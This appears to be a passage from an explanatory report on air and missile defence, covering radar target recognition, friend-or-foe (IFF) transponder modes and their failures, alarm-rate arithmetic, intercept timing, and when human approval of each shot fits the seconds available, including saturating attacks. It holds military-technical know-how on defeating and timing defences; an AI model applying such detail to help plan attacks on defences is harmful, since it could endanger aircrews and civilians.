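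The new examples are also hard to get. An air force can fly its own jets past a radar from every angle, but an enemy won't provide its missiles for such measurements. Even a known type may look different on radar in combat. *Non-Cooperative Target Recognition by Means of Singular Value Decomposition* notes that reliable recognition requires earlier measurements of the target at a similar angle and carrying similar equipment, such as pods or missiles. It adds that good test scores often come from comparing measurements made under similar conditions, at a signal strength that may not be available in combat.

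An opponent can use decoys and jamming to mislead radar. Wang and colleagues found that groups of simple reflectors can produce a few strong peaks like a ship's. They reduced the confusion by checking what kind of surface had probably produced each peak. Jamming can bury a profile in noise or add false features to it, and Xia and colleagues leave complex interference to future work. Others are trying to recognise the target and the jamming together, as the full title of *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) proposes. High accuracy on clean profiles doesn't show how well a network will work against decoys or jamming.

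### The cost in radar time

Observing a target takes longer than classifying it. The airliner network needs about 3 milliseconds per profile, but the radar has to collect the echo first. Looking for engine lines on each of 50 tracks for 10 milliseconds every two seconds would take a quarter of the radar's time, which it also needs for searching and guiding interceptors.

Small drones are harder to identify this way because their rotors turn more slowly than jet engines and have fewer blades, which puts the lines closer together. *Second-Order Characterization of Micro Doppler Radar Signatures of Drone Swarms* (Westerkam, Damkjær and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified model in which the spacing of the lines is again the number of blades times the rotation rate, so a two-bladed rotor turning 83 times a second would produce lines about 166 Hz apart. The echoes from plastic blades are also weak.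 *μDopplerTag* (Yerushalimov, Vovchuk and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual limit for detecting their signature at about 1 km, even with advanced radars.

The short-range radar design in *Modular Performance Analysis of a Cascaded TDM-MIMO FMCW Radar* uses 7,143 consecutive pulses over half a second to classify a drone by its rotors, compared with 128 pulses per block for detection alone. Classifying fifty drones one after another would take 25 seconds. Shorter observations are risky because, as *Introduction to Drone Detection Radar with Emphasis on Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)* notes, too little data can produce a wrong blade count. Rai, Alex and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements*, propose sending only some of the pulses, at random times, and using the gaps to look elsewhere. So far they have shown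 this in simulation.

### Adding other evidence

Combining measurements helps most when each covers a weakness of the others. *A Complete Automatic Target Recognition System* combines echo strength, blade lines and motion to classify small, slow, low-flying targets. A hovering drone's motion gives little evidence of what it is, but its turning rotors still produce blade lines.

When a target approaches head-on, a radar range profile gives its length but almost nothing about its width. An infrared camera can supply the width, though not the length. If each pixel covers 50 millionths of a radian, it spans half a metre at 10 km, so a fighter's 10-metre wingspan covers about 20 pixels and a cruise missile's 2.5-metre span about 5. The camera uses none of the radar's time and emits no signal, but it cannot measure range by itself. Cloud or thick haze can also block its view, while radar keeps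 working in most weather.

The gain can be large even if each sensor is imperfect. In the earlier invented example, with a thousand friendly jets for every missile, the odds were six to one that a fast, low track was a jet. Suppose the camera reports narrow wings 20 times as often for missiles as for jets. Such a report would make the odds about three to one that the track is a missile. Equally strong evidence from a range profile would raise them to 64 to one, if the two sensors' errors are independent. They may not be, because a small, distant target is hard for both. Under low cloud the camera provides no evidence, and the crew has only the radar.

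## What does it mean when an aircraft does not answer the friend-or-foe signal?

Range profiles and engine lines can show that a track is a jet, but not whose jet it is. To find out, IFF uses a radio set alongside the radar, called the *interrogator*, to send a coded question that the aircraft's transponder answers automatically. An air defence crew can rely on a valid reply, but a missing reply is much harder to interpret.

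### Interrogation and reply

The first transponders, used in the Second World War, answered the radar's own pulses, and the reply appeared on the screen just beyond the aircraft's echo (Defense Science Board, 1996). Engineers later gave IFF its own frequencies, 1,030 MHz for the question and 1,090 MHz for the reply, so that one transponder could work with any radar. Civil aviation adopted the same frequencies after a mid-air collision over New York. By the mid-1990s, about 183,000 civilian transponders and 14,500 American military ones used these frequencies.

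The delay of the reply gives the aircraft's range, and the direction of the antenna gives its bearing. The computer then attaches the reply to the track nearest that position. The content of the reply depends on the *mode* of the question.

| Mode | Users | Content of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Military | Two-digit mission code |
| 2 | Military | Four-digit unit code |
| 3/A | Military and civil | Four-digit code that a controller assigns to the flight |
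| C | Military and civil | Altitude |
| S | Mainly civil | The aircraft's permanent address, altitude and other data |
| 4 | Military | Encrypted "friend", with no further detail |
| 5 | Military | Encrypted "friend", with room for more data |

A Mode 3/A code has four digits, each from 0 to 7, which allows 4,096 codes. Transponders send them unencrypted, and a pilot can set any of them, so a civil reply is only moderate evidence of who is flying.

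In the encrypted modes, the interrogator sends a scrambled number, and only a transponder with the same secret key can work out the right response. In Mode 4, the response is three pulses after a delay that the key determines. If there were 16 possible delays, a transponder without the key would guess right one time in 16, and ten times in a row less than once in a trillion. Mode 4 codes changed once a day, while Mode 5 codes change every few seconds, according to Asia Times. Defense Daily (2019) reported that the United States and NATO required Mode 5 to replace Mode 4 by 30 June 2020.

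Encryption also stops an enemy from sending its own queries and tracking aircraft by their replies. In its 1996 report, the Defense Science Board considered this a bigger worry than enemy aircraft passing as friendly. To avoid being tracked this way, pilots may put their transponders on standby near enemy forces. *Mark XIIA IFF*, from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), describes a Mode 5 feature that sends a last query before firing, which a transponder answers even on standby.

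### Replies and silence

IFF sorts tracks into those that give a friendly reply and those that don't. The 1996 report adds that an aircraft without a friendly reply is "not necessarily a hostile".

A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that a friend sent it, because an enemy can hardly ever produce one. There can still be doubt about which aircraft sent it. At 1,090 MHz the wavelength is about 27 cm, so a 5-metre antenna makes a beam nearly 3 km wide at a range of 50 km. If a friend and an enemy fly close together inside that beam, the computer may attach the friend's reply to the enemy's track.

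An object that does not answer may be an enemy aircraft or a missile. It may also be a friendly aircraft whose transponder is broken, switched off or loaded with an old key, or an allied aircraft that never received the key. When an aircraft turns, its wing can block its antenna. An airliner carries no encrypted mode, so it never answers Mode 4 or Mode 5, and a crew that sends only military signals cannot identify it as civilian.

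The crew of an aircraft that does not answer may not know that anything is wrong. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) concluded that the IFF on the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. Procedures existed for flying home without IFF, but a crew could follow them only if it knew about the fault.

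Replies can also be lost. A Mode 3/A reply lasts about 20 microseconds, equivalent to 3 km of range, so replies from two aircraft in the same beam overlap if their ranges differ by less than that. MITRE (2020) explains that Mode S avoids this by addressing one aircraft at a time. Mode 5 transponders instead add a random delay to their replies. FlightGlobal also lists limited range, fading from reflected signals and interference from civil air traffic control among the weaknesses of the older military system.

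Too many questions can block a transponder as well. An Army briefing after the 2003 invasion of Iraq reported that this had happened in earlier tests and exercises, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). If 40 interrogators each sent 100 questions a second, and each question a transponder accepted occupied it for 100 microseconds, it would miss more than a quarter of the questions. Each battery that adds its own questions to be safe makes the transponder slightly more likely to miss questions from the others.

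Finally, the fault may lie with the air defence crew's own equipment. The interrogator may be broken or lack the day's codes, or the software may drop a valid reply before it reaches the screen. Any of these faults can make every friendly aircraft seem silent at once.

After a friendly-fire loss, people often suspect a fault in the friend-or-foe system (IFF) before there is evidence of one. U.S. Central Command attributed the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 to apparent friendly fire, as NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives* reported. Early findings pointed to a single Kuwaiti fighter, and an IFF fault was only speculation, according to Up in the Sky's *Drie Amerikaanse F-15's verloren door toedoen van één F-18* (2026). On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down off Oman. People familiar with the initial review blame another American fighter, according to Gordon's *Friendly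 Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (2026). Central Command has said only that it is investigating the cause.

### Other sources of identity

A crew need not rely on IFF alone. The Army's 2003 briefing distinguished *positive* identification, by electronic means such as IFF and radar, from *procedural* identification, by agreed rules about who flies where. It rated the electronic means as unreliable and urged crews to use procedures too.

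Data links are the main electronic addition to the friend-or-foe signal. On Link 16, a radio network that American and allied forces share, aircraft report their own positions, and a friendly symbol appears on everyone's screen. This only works if the aircraft has a working terminal and the battery has a working connection. The computer also has to match each report to the right radar track. A jet flying at 250 m/s moves 2.5 km in the ten seconds after a report, and a radar that is misaligned by one degree places an object 100 km away about 1.7 km from its true position. If the computer can't reconcile the two positions, it may show one friendly jet as two objects, a friend and an unknown beside it.

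The 1996 report also proposed using the link in the other direction. A crew about to fire would broadcast its target's position, and any friendly aircraft there would automatically send back a "don't shoot me" message. The reply would have to arrive within a few seconds, and like IFF, this method cannot protect an aircraft whose radio has failed.

An air defence crew uses flight plans to know which aircraft should be in the air, and when. The plans go out of date when a mission runs late, a jet diverts to another base or commanders change its task in flight. A crew that believes all friendly aircraft have landed will treat a late one as unidentified.

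The Patriot of 1987 already counted flying in a safe corridor in a track's favour, and an aircraft needs only navigation equipment to follow one. The Defense Science Board's 2005 report recommended corridors as extra protection alongside repairs to IFF. But a damaged jet, or one short of fuel, may have to leave the corridor, and a battery may not have the current map. Planners can also route a corridor badly. The Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights, but the inquiry found that whoever wrote them had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were.

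Controllers, on the ground or in a radar aircraft, can often identify an aircraft that does not answer the signal by calling its pilot. They see more of the sky than one battery does and may have tracked the aircraft since take-off. Calling the pilot takes time and requires a working radio link. The Army briefing described communications as a choke point and recommended that controllers be able to talk directly to aircraft.

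Commanders can require several of these sources to agree before anyone fires. In the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition fighter pilot needed three things: no friendly IFF reply, a positive sign that the target was hostile, and agreement from another source, such as a radar aircraft. The coalition shot down none of its own aircraft. The 1996 report attributes this only partly to the rules, because few Iraqi aircraft flew and ground batteries could hold their fire. The rules also excluded some fighters that lacked the equipment to satisfy them. When American forces tested putting fighters and missile batteries in the same airspace in the early 1990s, friendly-fire rates exceeded 30 per cent in some trials. The report does not take that figure literally and attributes it to a lack of practice with a complicated arrangement.

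### How many alarms are aircraft?

The usefulness of a friend-or-foe (IFF) check, like that of speed and height, depends on the mix of traffic. The numbers here are illustrative and don't describe any real system.

Suppose a battery's radar follows 1,000 tracks in a week, of which 10 are missiles and 990 are friendly aircraft. Its classifier catches 99 per cent of the missiles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the aircraft as missiles. That produces 9.9 alarms from missiles and 9.9 from aircraft. Half of the alarms come from aircraft, even though the classifier is right 99 per cent of the time, because there are 99 times as many aircraft as missiles.

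Suppose the crew also uses a friend-or-foe (IFF) check and discards any alarm that comes with a valid reply. Missiles never reply, and the check fails for 1 per cent of aircraft, independently of the classifier's mistakes. All 9.9 missile alarms remain, but only about 0.1 aircraft alarms, so about one remaining alarm in a hundred is an aircraft. If the IFF is switched off, half of the alarms are aircraft again.

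Multiplying odds gives the same result. The odds that a track is a missile start at 1 to 99, and the classifier's alarm raises them to 1 to 1. A missile is 100 times as likely as an aircraft not to answer the friend-or-foe signal, so a missing reply raises the odds to 100 to 1.

With the same classifier and the same IFF, different traffic gives very different results.

| Traffic | Missile alarms | Aircraft alarms without IFF | Aircraft share without IFF | Aircraft share with IFF |
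|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 missiles, 990 aircraft | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% | 1% |
| 10 missiles, 9,990 aircraft | 9.9 | 99.9 | 91% | 9% |
| 100 missiles, 900 aircraft | 99 | 9 | 8% | 0.1% |

A failure rate of 1 per cent may be too low. The 2005 report judged that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in Iraq and that training exercises had shown the same problem before the war. With a failure rate of 10 per cent, the aircraft share in the first row would rise from 1 per cent to 9 per cent.

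Even very rare failures matter in a real campaign. The 2005 report estimated that, with about 60 Patriot batteries in and around Iraq, there could have been millions of occasions on which a battery observed a friendly aircraft. If one in a million of these had led to a wrong shot, there would have been two or three wrong shots in a month.

### Checks that fail together

Aircraft fall from one in two alarms to one in a hundred only if the classifier and IFF fail independently. But the aircraft that the classifier gets wrong may also be more likely to have a failed transponder. A jet with battle damage, for example, may lose electrical power and descend unusually steeply, so that it does not reply and also looks like a missile. If IFF fails for 30 per cent of the aircraft that the classifier wrongly flags, about three aircraft a week still cause alarms, and they make up almost a quarter of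 the total. The overall IFF failure rate could still be 1 per cent, so a test that measured only the average would miss the problem.

Additional checks help less if they share a cause of failure. If a data link also fails for 1 per cent of aircraft, and does so independently of the IFF, only one alarm in about 10,000 is an aircraft. But if half of the failures come from a shared power supply that takes out both, the figure is about one in 200, so the second check halves the errors instead of cutting them a hundredfold.

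Problems on the defender's side can also affect several means of identification at once. A battery without a good connection to headquarters may lack both the day's IFF codes and the wider air picture, as the Tornado inquiry found of the Patriot battery in 2003. When the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet in December 2024, faults had affected the ship's IFF and data link, as well as the radar of the aircraft watching from overhead, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

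A crew can also count the same evidence twice. The Patriot computer of 2003 used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for labelling a track a missile. An operator who saw that label and then noticed that the track had not replied might take this as confirmation. But the computer had already counted the missing reply, so it should not make the operator more confident in the label.

### An outage the crew doesn't know about

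A failure rate of 1 per cent can mean that one transponder in a hundred is broken at any time, or that the battery's interrogator is down for one week in a hundred. Both produce the same long-run average of about one aircraft among the alarms every ten weeks. With broken transponders the risk is small every week, but a failing interrogator puts about ten aircraft among the alarms in the week it is down and none in the other 99.

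Over the 99 weeks when the interrogator works, the crew learns to trust a missing reply as a sign of a missile. When the interrogator fails, no aircraft replies, so a missing reply no longer helps tell a missile from an aircraft. A crew that doesn't know about the failure still multiplies the odds of a missile by 100, and is 99 per cent sure that an alarm is a missile when the real chance is 50 per cent. A crew that knew would look for other evidence, if it had time.

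Suppose the interrogator is down 5 per cent of the time, at moments the crew can't recognise. Overall, about 6 per cent of the alarms are then aircraft, and more than four-fifths of those aircraft alarms occur while the interrogator is down. Improving the transponders would hardly reduce them, but telling the crew about the outages would help, because the crew could change how it interprets an alarm.

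A total outage should be easy to notice if the crew looks for it. If each transponder independently has a 1 per cent chance of having failed, three known friends will all be silent at once only one time in a million, so a fault in the interrogator is a far better explanation. Intermittent faults are harder to spot, because some replies still arrive. Gettysburg's operators described several kinds, including old replies that stayed on the screen. The people who notice a fault must also tell others. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the operators who had just taken over on Gettysburg did not know the IFF was malfunctioning.

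After the Tornado inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a test exchange with a controller after each take-off. In the illustrative battery, a test that caught nine in ten faulty transponders would cut the share of alarms that are aircraft from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, provided that aircraft with known faults turned back or took a protected route home. The test would not reveal a fault in the battery's own interrogator. Air traffic control radars use a test transponder at a fixed, known position to check for such faults. If its reply disappears from the screen, the fault is probably in the operators' own equipment.

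## How many seconds does a crew have against one missile?

A missile keeps approaching while the crew tracks it, sends an IFF query and checks flight plans. The time available depends mainly on how far away the radar first detects the missile, how fast it flies, and how close the defenders can let it come. The calculations here assume one missile flying straight at the radar at a steady speed. When many missiles arrive at once, the same crew and equipment have to deal with all of them, so there is less time for each.

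### The radar horizon

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth's surface curves away beneath them, so a low-flying missile stays out of view until it is quite close. From a height h, the horizon lies at a distance of about √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by using a radius a third larger than the real one, about 8,500 km. With heights in metres, the distance comes to 4.12√h kilometres. The missile has a horizon of its own, and the radar can first see it when the two distances meet:

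horizon in km = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

A missile flying at 5 metres comes into view of a ship's radar 25 metres above the sea at about 30 km. The radar's height contributes 20.6 km of that and the missile's height 9.2 km. The same calculation in RF Essentials gives 31.8 km for a radar at 30 metres, or 63.8 km if the target flies at 100 metres. The radar's contribution grows only with the square root of its height, so doubling the height from 25 to 50 metres adds about 8.5 km.

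### The last useful launch

The crew doesn't have until the missile arrives. It has until the last moment at which an interceptor can still meet the missile far enough away. That moment depends on four quantities:

- Rd, the detection range, at which the radar first sees the missile
- Rmin, the closest acceptable intercept. Any nearer, and wreckage may still hit the ship, or the interceptor may not have had room to steer
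- vm, the missile's speed
- vi, the interceptor's average speed

The missile takes (Rd − Rmin)/vm seconds to reach the closest acceptable point, and the interceptor needs Rmin/vi seconds to get there. Subtracting one from the other gives the time from detection to the last useful launch:

time = [Rd − Rmin(1 + vm/vi)] / vm

The 1987 Patriot computer worked out its waiting time in the same way.

Suppose Rmin is 2 km and the interceptor averages 900 m/s. A missile detected at 30 km and flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, takes 93 seconds to come within 2 km. The interceptor needs about 2 seconds to fly out that far, so the last useful launch comes about 90 seconds after detection. In that time the radar has to confirm the detection over several looks, the computer has to calculate an intercept, and the launcher has to fire. If all this takes 10 seconds, the crew has about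 80 seconds left.

A missile flying at 900 m/s covers the same 28 km in 31 seconds. After the interceptor's flight and the system's reaction, about 19 seconds remain for any extra tracking and the crew's decision. In the earlier example, a radar needed about ten seconds to measure sideways motion well. If the crew waits for that measurement, it has about 9 seconds left to decide.

Even within the limit, the longer the crew waits, the closer the missile gets before it is intercepted. If the crew fires at the 900 m/s missile as soon as the system is ready, the interceptor meets it about 10 km away. Each second of waiting brings the meeting point 450 metres closer, or 225 metres closer for the 300 m/s missile.

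### Time for a second shot

An interceptor can miss, so a crew that wants to see the result and fire again has to launch its first shot early enough for the second to meet the missile at 2 km.

The crew has about 4 seconds against the 900 m/s missile and about 71 seconds against the 300 m/s missile. For the faster missile, the second interceptor has to launch when the missile is 4 km away. If the crew and computer need 5 seconds to judge whether the first shot hit, the first intercept must happen at 8.5 km. The first interceptor takes 9.4 seconds to fly that far, during which the missile covers another 8.5 km, so the interceptor must launch when the missile is 17 km away. The missile takes about 14 seconds to get from 30 km to 17 km, and the system needs 10 of those seconds to react.

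The crew could instead fire two interceptors under one approval, without waiting to see whether the first one hit. Suppose each hits 70 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Firing both stops the missile 91 per cent of the time, and so does firing the second only if the first misses, but the first method always uses two interceptors while the second uses 1.3 on average. A slow approval that leaves no time to check the first shot can therefore use more interceptors even when the missile is stopped.

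### When the radar sees the missile sooner or later

Detection range matters more than anything else in the formula. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses programmes for the US Congress, similarly found radar range to be the most significant factor in cruise missile defence when it studied defending the whole country, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs of Cruise Missile Defense May Top Benefits, Suggests CBO* (2021).

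The table keeps the other values fixed and shows the seconds left for people after the system's reaction.

| First detection | 300 m/s, one shot | 300 m/s, time for a second | 900 m/s, one shot | 900 m/s, time for a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km (a ridge blocks the view) | 14 | 5 | none | none |
| 15 km (late detection at sea) | 31 | 21 | 2 | none |
| 30 km (radar at 25 m) | 80 | 71 | 19 | 4 |
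| 38 km (radar at 50 m) | 109 | 99 | 28 | 14 |
| 150 km (airborne radar, or a high-flying missile) | 481 | 471 | 152 | 138 |

Radar can detect a missile late even over open water, because a sea-skimming missile returns a weak echo from among the waves. In January 2024 a missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement then attacking ships in the Red Sea, came within a nautical mile of an American destroyer before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*). At 300 m/s, a missile covers a nautical mile in about 6 seconds. A missile can get that close because the ship detected it late or because earlier interceptors missed.

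Raising the sensor gives the largest gains. Rumbaugh and Karako (2021), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compare sensors watching for a target at 300 feet (about 90 metres). A sensor 10 feet off the ground sees it at about 25 nautical miles (46 km). One on a tethered balloon at 10,000 feet sees it at 144 nautical miles (267 km), and one on an aircraft at 60,000 feet at about 323 nautical miles (598 km). The horizon sets these limits, and a small sensor may lack the power to detect a cruise missile that far away. They also note that an elevated sensor needs a robust network to deliver its data, and balloons have trouble with weather. One American prototype balloon broke loose in 2015 and drifted hundreds of miles before it crashed.

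Unless the aircraft's data are accurate enough to guide an interceptor, the ship may still have to wait until its own radar detects the missile. But with eight minutes of warning, the crew can classify and identify the missile, and even approve firing at it, while it is still below the ship's horizon.

Over-the-horizon radars bounce their signals off the upper atmosphere to detect targets thousands of kilometres away. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they could give hours of warning of long-range cruise missiles, though without a detailed picture. A missile flying at 250 m/s needs more than two hours to cover 2,000 km. The warning would be too imprecise to fire on, but it would give commanders time to clear friendly aircraft from the area.

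### Ballistic missiles

A ship's radar horizon hides very little of a ballistic missile's flight. A missile fired from 300 km away on a minimum-energy path rises above the horizon before it is 5 km up, climbs to roughly 75 km, and takes about four minutes to arrive. From 100 km away, the whole flight takes under two and a half minutes.

The closest acceptable intercept is also further out for a ballistic missile, because its wreckage keeps falling towards the target. Suppose Rmin is 20 km, the missile flies at 1,500 m/s, and the interceptor and reaction time are as before. If the radar picks up the missile one minute from impact, 90 km away, the crew has about 14 seconds. With two minutes' notice it has about 74 seconds, or about 2 seconds if it wants to see whether the first shot hit before firing again.

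American officers have described similar times. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then deputy commander of US forces in the Middle East, told a television interviewer that a destroyer captain has "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot down an anti-ship ballistic missile flying at around Mach 5. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, said in the same programme that his ship sees the missiles one to two minutes out, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. These times match the formula partly by luck, since the 20 km and 900 m/s are invented, but they show how a minute or more of warning can leave only seconds to decide.

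Commander Jeremy Robertson of the destroyer USS Carney gave a slightly wider range, 9 to 20 seconds "from start to finish". His crew had to determine whether the missile was coming towards the ship and whether an interceptor could reach it, then make sure nobody was out on deck, where a launch could hurt them (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). If the 9 to 20 seconds includes those checks, only part of that time is available for the approval itself. Robertson also said the ship needed full confidence in its tactical action officers, who run the fight from the combat information center (Correll, 2024, *Inside the USS Carney’s harrowing and unprecedented deployment*). A decision that had to wait for the captain to reach the room would often come too late.

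These officers were describing their own side's performance to reporters, so they may have made the process sound better than it was. Their accounts do show that people can take part in a decision made this quickly. By February 2024, four American warships in the area had shot down more than a dozen anti-ship ballistic missiles.

Land batteries have had a little longer. When Iran attacked Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025, the American Patriot crews there expected to have "approximately two minutes, 120 seconds" to succeed or fail, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters in *Second Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer* (Caine, 2025). He said a lieutenant of 25 or 26 was in charge of the defence. The crews had received warnings that morning. Before anything appeared on the radar, most people had left the base, higher headquarters had told the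 crews to point their launchers north, and the soldiers outside had handed control of the missiles to the lieutenant. Much had therefore been decided before the two minutes began, but Caine still said that the crews had "only seconds" for complex decisions.

A missile flying at 2,000 m/s must be detected 240 km away to give two minutes of warning. With the same hypothetical interceptor, the crew has about 78 seconds to approve one shot, but too little time to see its result and then fire again.

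### Hypersonic weapons and warning from space

A hypersonic weapon flies at more than five times the speed of sound, as many ballistic missiles do, but it stays lower and can turn. A ballistic missile that peaks at 300 km is above the horizon of a ground radar more than 2,000 km away. A weapon gliding at 30 km comes over the horizon at about 720 km, which at 2,000 m/s is six minutes from impact. Few radars that travel with a battery could detect a small object that far off, so the practical warning is shorter. The 90-second warning in a Pentagon hypersonic scenario, now a subject of political argument, would mean detection at 180 km and leave about 48 seconds to approve one shot. Because the weapon can turn, the computer can't be sure until late in its flight where it will be when the interceptor arrives, or even which place it threatens.

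Satellites help here because they can view the whole flight from above. Infrared sensors can detect a rocket's hot exhaust soon after launch, and the United States has used satellites for this since the early 1970s. But the exhaust stops when the motor burns out, and following the weapon after that takes more sensors in lower orbits. Rumbaugh and Karako noted in 2021 that six successive administrations had planned such a layer without deploying more than a few demonstration satellites. The CBO judged that any defence against hypersonic weapons would probably need a robust set of sensors in space, according to the Arms Control Association's *CBO Projects Skyrocketing Missile Defense Costs*.

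A person has plenty of time to approve a shot at a long-range nuclear missile in some phases of its flight and almost none in others. Lamb (2026), a physicist who has chaired missile-defence studies for the American Physical Society, puts the boost phase, while the motors burn, at about 3 minutes. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and spends about 30 seconds coming back down through the atmosphere. An approval step fits easily into the coasting phase but badly into the boost phase. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile-defence programme, later named Golden Dome, that is to include interceptors in orbit able to hit missiles in that phase.

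If a missile burns for 180 seconds, and satellites and computers need 45 of those to detect it and work out its direction, 135 seconds remain. An interceptor that launches immediately and averages 5 km/s can reach a missile up to 675 km away in that time. If a person takes 35 seconds to approve the launch, the reach falls to 500 km, because each second of waiting shortens it by 5 km.

Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so most of them are out of reach of a launch site at any moment. An interceptor with a reach of 675 km covers about 1/360 of the Earth's surface. Waiting 35 seconds for a person to decide cuts the reach to 500 km and the coverage to about 1/650. If the interceptors are spread evenly and their height is ignored, the defence would need about 360 in orbit to have one within reach on average, or about 650 with the wait. If the missile burned for only two minutes, the same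 wait would raise the number from about 1,150 to about 4,060.

The *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems* named the time window as the chief difficulty for boost-phase defence, because detection, decision, launch and interception must all fit inside it. According to Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003), the study found such a defence virtually impossible in all but a few limited circumstances. Launching satellites has become much cheaper since then, which weakens objections based on cost, but it doesn't lengthen the time an enemy's rocket burns. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, still consider space-based interceptors an expensive and brittle defence that an adversary could easily get round.

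### Where one approval fits

Against a single drone or subsonic cruise missile, there is normally time for a person to approve the shot. A radar that detects a 50 m/s drone only 10 km away leaves about two and a half minutes, and a subsonic missile coming over a ship's horizon leaves more than a minute, even with a second shot in reserve. Approval takes little of that time. Identifying the object can take much longer, especially among civilian traffic. CBO's *National Cruise Missile Defense* warned that any delay in positively identifying a cruise missile over the United States would seriously challenge the defence, and that even advanced battle management systems might struggle to respond in time. Removing the approval step wouldn't remove that delay unless the defenders were willing to fire at unidentified targets.

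Anti-radiation missiles usually leave enough time as well, if the radar detects them far away. One flying at 900 m/s and detected 60 km away gives the crew about 52 seconds. The Patriot crew that mistook a British Tornado for such a missile and shot it down in 2003 had about one minute to decide. The Ministry of Defence reported that if the crew had held its fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed. The crew had followed its training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

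Against ballistic missiles and supersonic sea-skimmers, there is time for one human approval only if the radar detects the missile at close to the greatest possible range, the person is already at the console with the authority to fire, and that approval also covers any second interceptor. A request to a distant headquarters would probably take up all 19 seconds in the sea-skimmer example.

A crew has too little time to approve firing when a fast missile appears late, from behind a ridge or low over the sea. If the 900 m/s missile appears at 15 km, the crew has 2 seconds to decide, which is hardly enough to read the label on the screen. At 10 km, the system's own 10-second reaction time is too long, so removing the human decision wouldn't save the ship. Only a faster system or a weapon that works at shorter range, such as a gun, could then stop the missile, and it would have to fire without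 human approval.

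## What happens to the approval step when many missiles arrive at once?

If the radar detects a missile early enough, one person can usually approve a shot at it in time. In a *saturating attack*, more missiles or drones arrive together than the defence can engage, and the rest keep coming while the operator considers the first. Removing the approval step prevents *leakers*, the attackers that get through, only if the defence has spare interceptors and fire-control channels. A *fire-control channel* is the equipment needed to guide interceptors to one target, and it stays busy until that engagement ends.

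### Approvals and channels

Suppose a group of subsonic missiles comes over a ship's horizon together, and the crew has the same 80 seconds as it had for one. An operator who takes 10 seconds over each approval can approve firing at eight missiles. If the ship has four channels and each engagement occupies one for 20 seconds, it can start about 16 engagements. The table shows how many missiles the ship never fires at if it uses one interceptor for each.

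| Missiles in the group | Interceptors ready | Never fired at, with approval | Never fired at, without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 32 | 4 | 0 |
| 20 | 32 | 12 | 4 |
| 40 | 32 | 32 | 24 |
| 20 | 8 | 12 | 12 |

Against six missiles, the approval step makes no difference to the defence. Against 20, dropping it allows eight more engagements, which would stop five or six more missiles if each interceptor hits 70 per cent of the time. Against 40, dropping it also allows eight more engagements, but most of the missiles still get through. If only eight interceptors are ready, dropping it allows no extra engagements.

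The operator slows the defence only when approvals come more slowly than channels become free. Here the operator approves one target every 10 seconds, while the four channels can engage a new one every 5 seconds. An operator who needed only 5 seconds would keep up, and so would the 10-second operator if the ship had only two channels.

A supersonic missile leaves the crew about 19 seconds. If each approval takes 10 seconds, the operator can approve only one engagement in that time, although the ship's four channels could engage four missiles. The second approval would come one second too late. Cutting the approval time to 9 seconds would let the ship engage two missiles.

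### Missiles that arrive one after another

If a subsonic missile appears every 15 seconds, the operator finishes with each before the next one comes, however long the attack lasts. If one appears every 8 seconds, the operator falls 2 seconds further behind each time. With an 80-second window, the operator can still approve the first 36 missiles in time, which covers nearly five minutes of the attack. After that, about one missile in five goes unapproved. With a 19-second window, the operator is too late to approve the sixth missile. If one appears every 2 seconds, the operator can eventually approve only one in five, though the channels could engage only two in five even without the approval step.

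Real attackers don't arrive at such regular intervals. In 1957 the operations researcher D. Y. Barrer compared attacking aircraft to customers who leave if a shop takes too long to serve them, as Improbable Research's *How waiting in line is like war* (2012) recounts. *Queueing Theory with Reneging* (Bocquet, 2005), written for Australia's defence science organisation, reviews the mathematics that grew out of this idea. Random arrivals tend to cluster, so a defence that could handle the average rate can still fail to engage some targets.

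Bocquet gives a formula that can be applied to the approval step. Suppose a missile appears every 20 seconds on average and approvals take 10 seconds on average, with both varying at random. The operator would be busy only about half the time. If the operator has 70 seconds to start on each missile, fewer than 1 per cent go unapproved. With only 9 seconds, about 19 per cent do. A crew with plenty of idle time can therefore still be too slow for fast missiles.

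### More operators, group approval and early approval

Two operators who divide the targets between them can approve 16 subsonic missiles in 80 seconds. The four channels can engage no more than that, so a third operator would add nothing. Against the supersonic missiles, the ship would need four operators, one for each channel. If two people must agree to every shot, the second adds no capacity.

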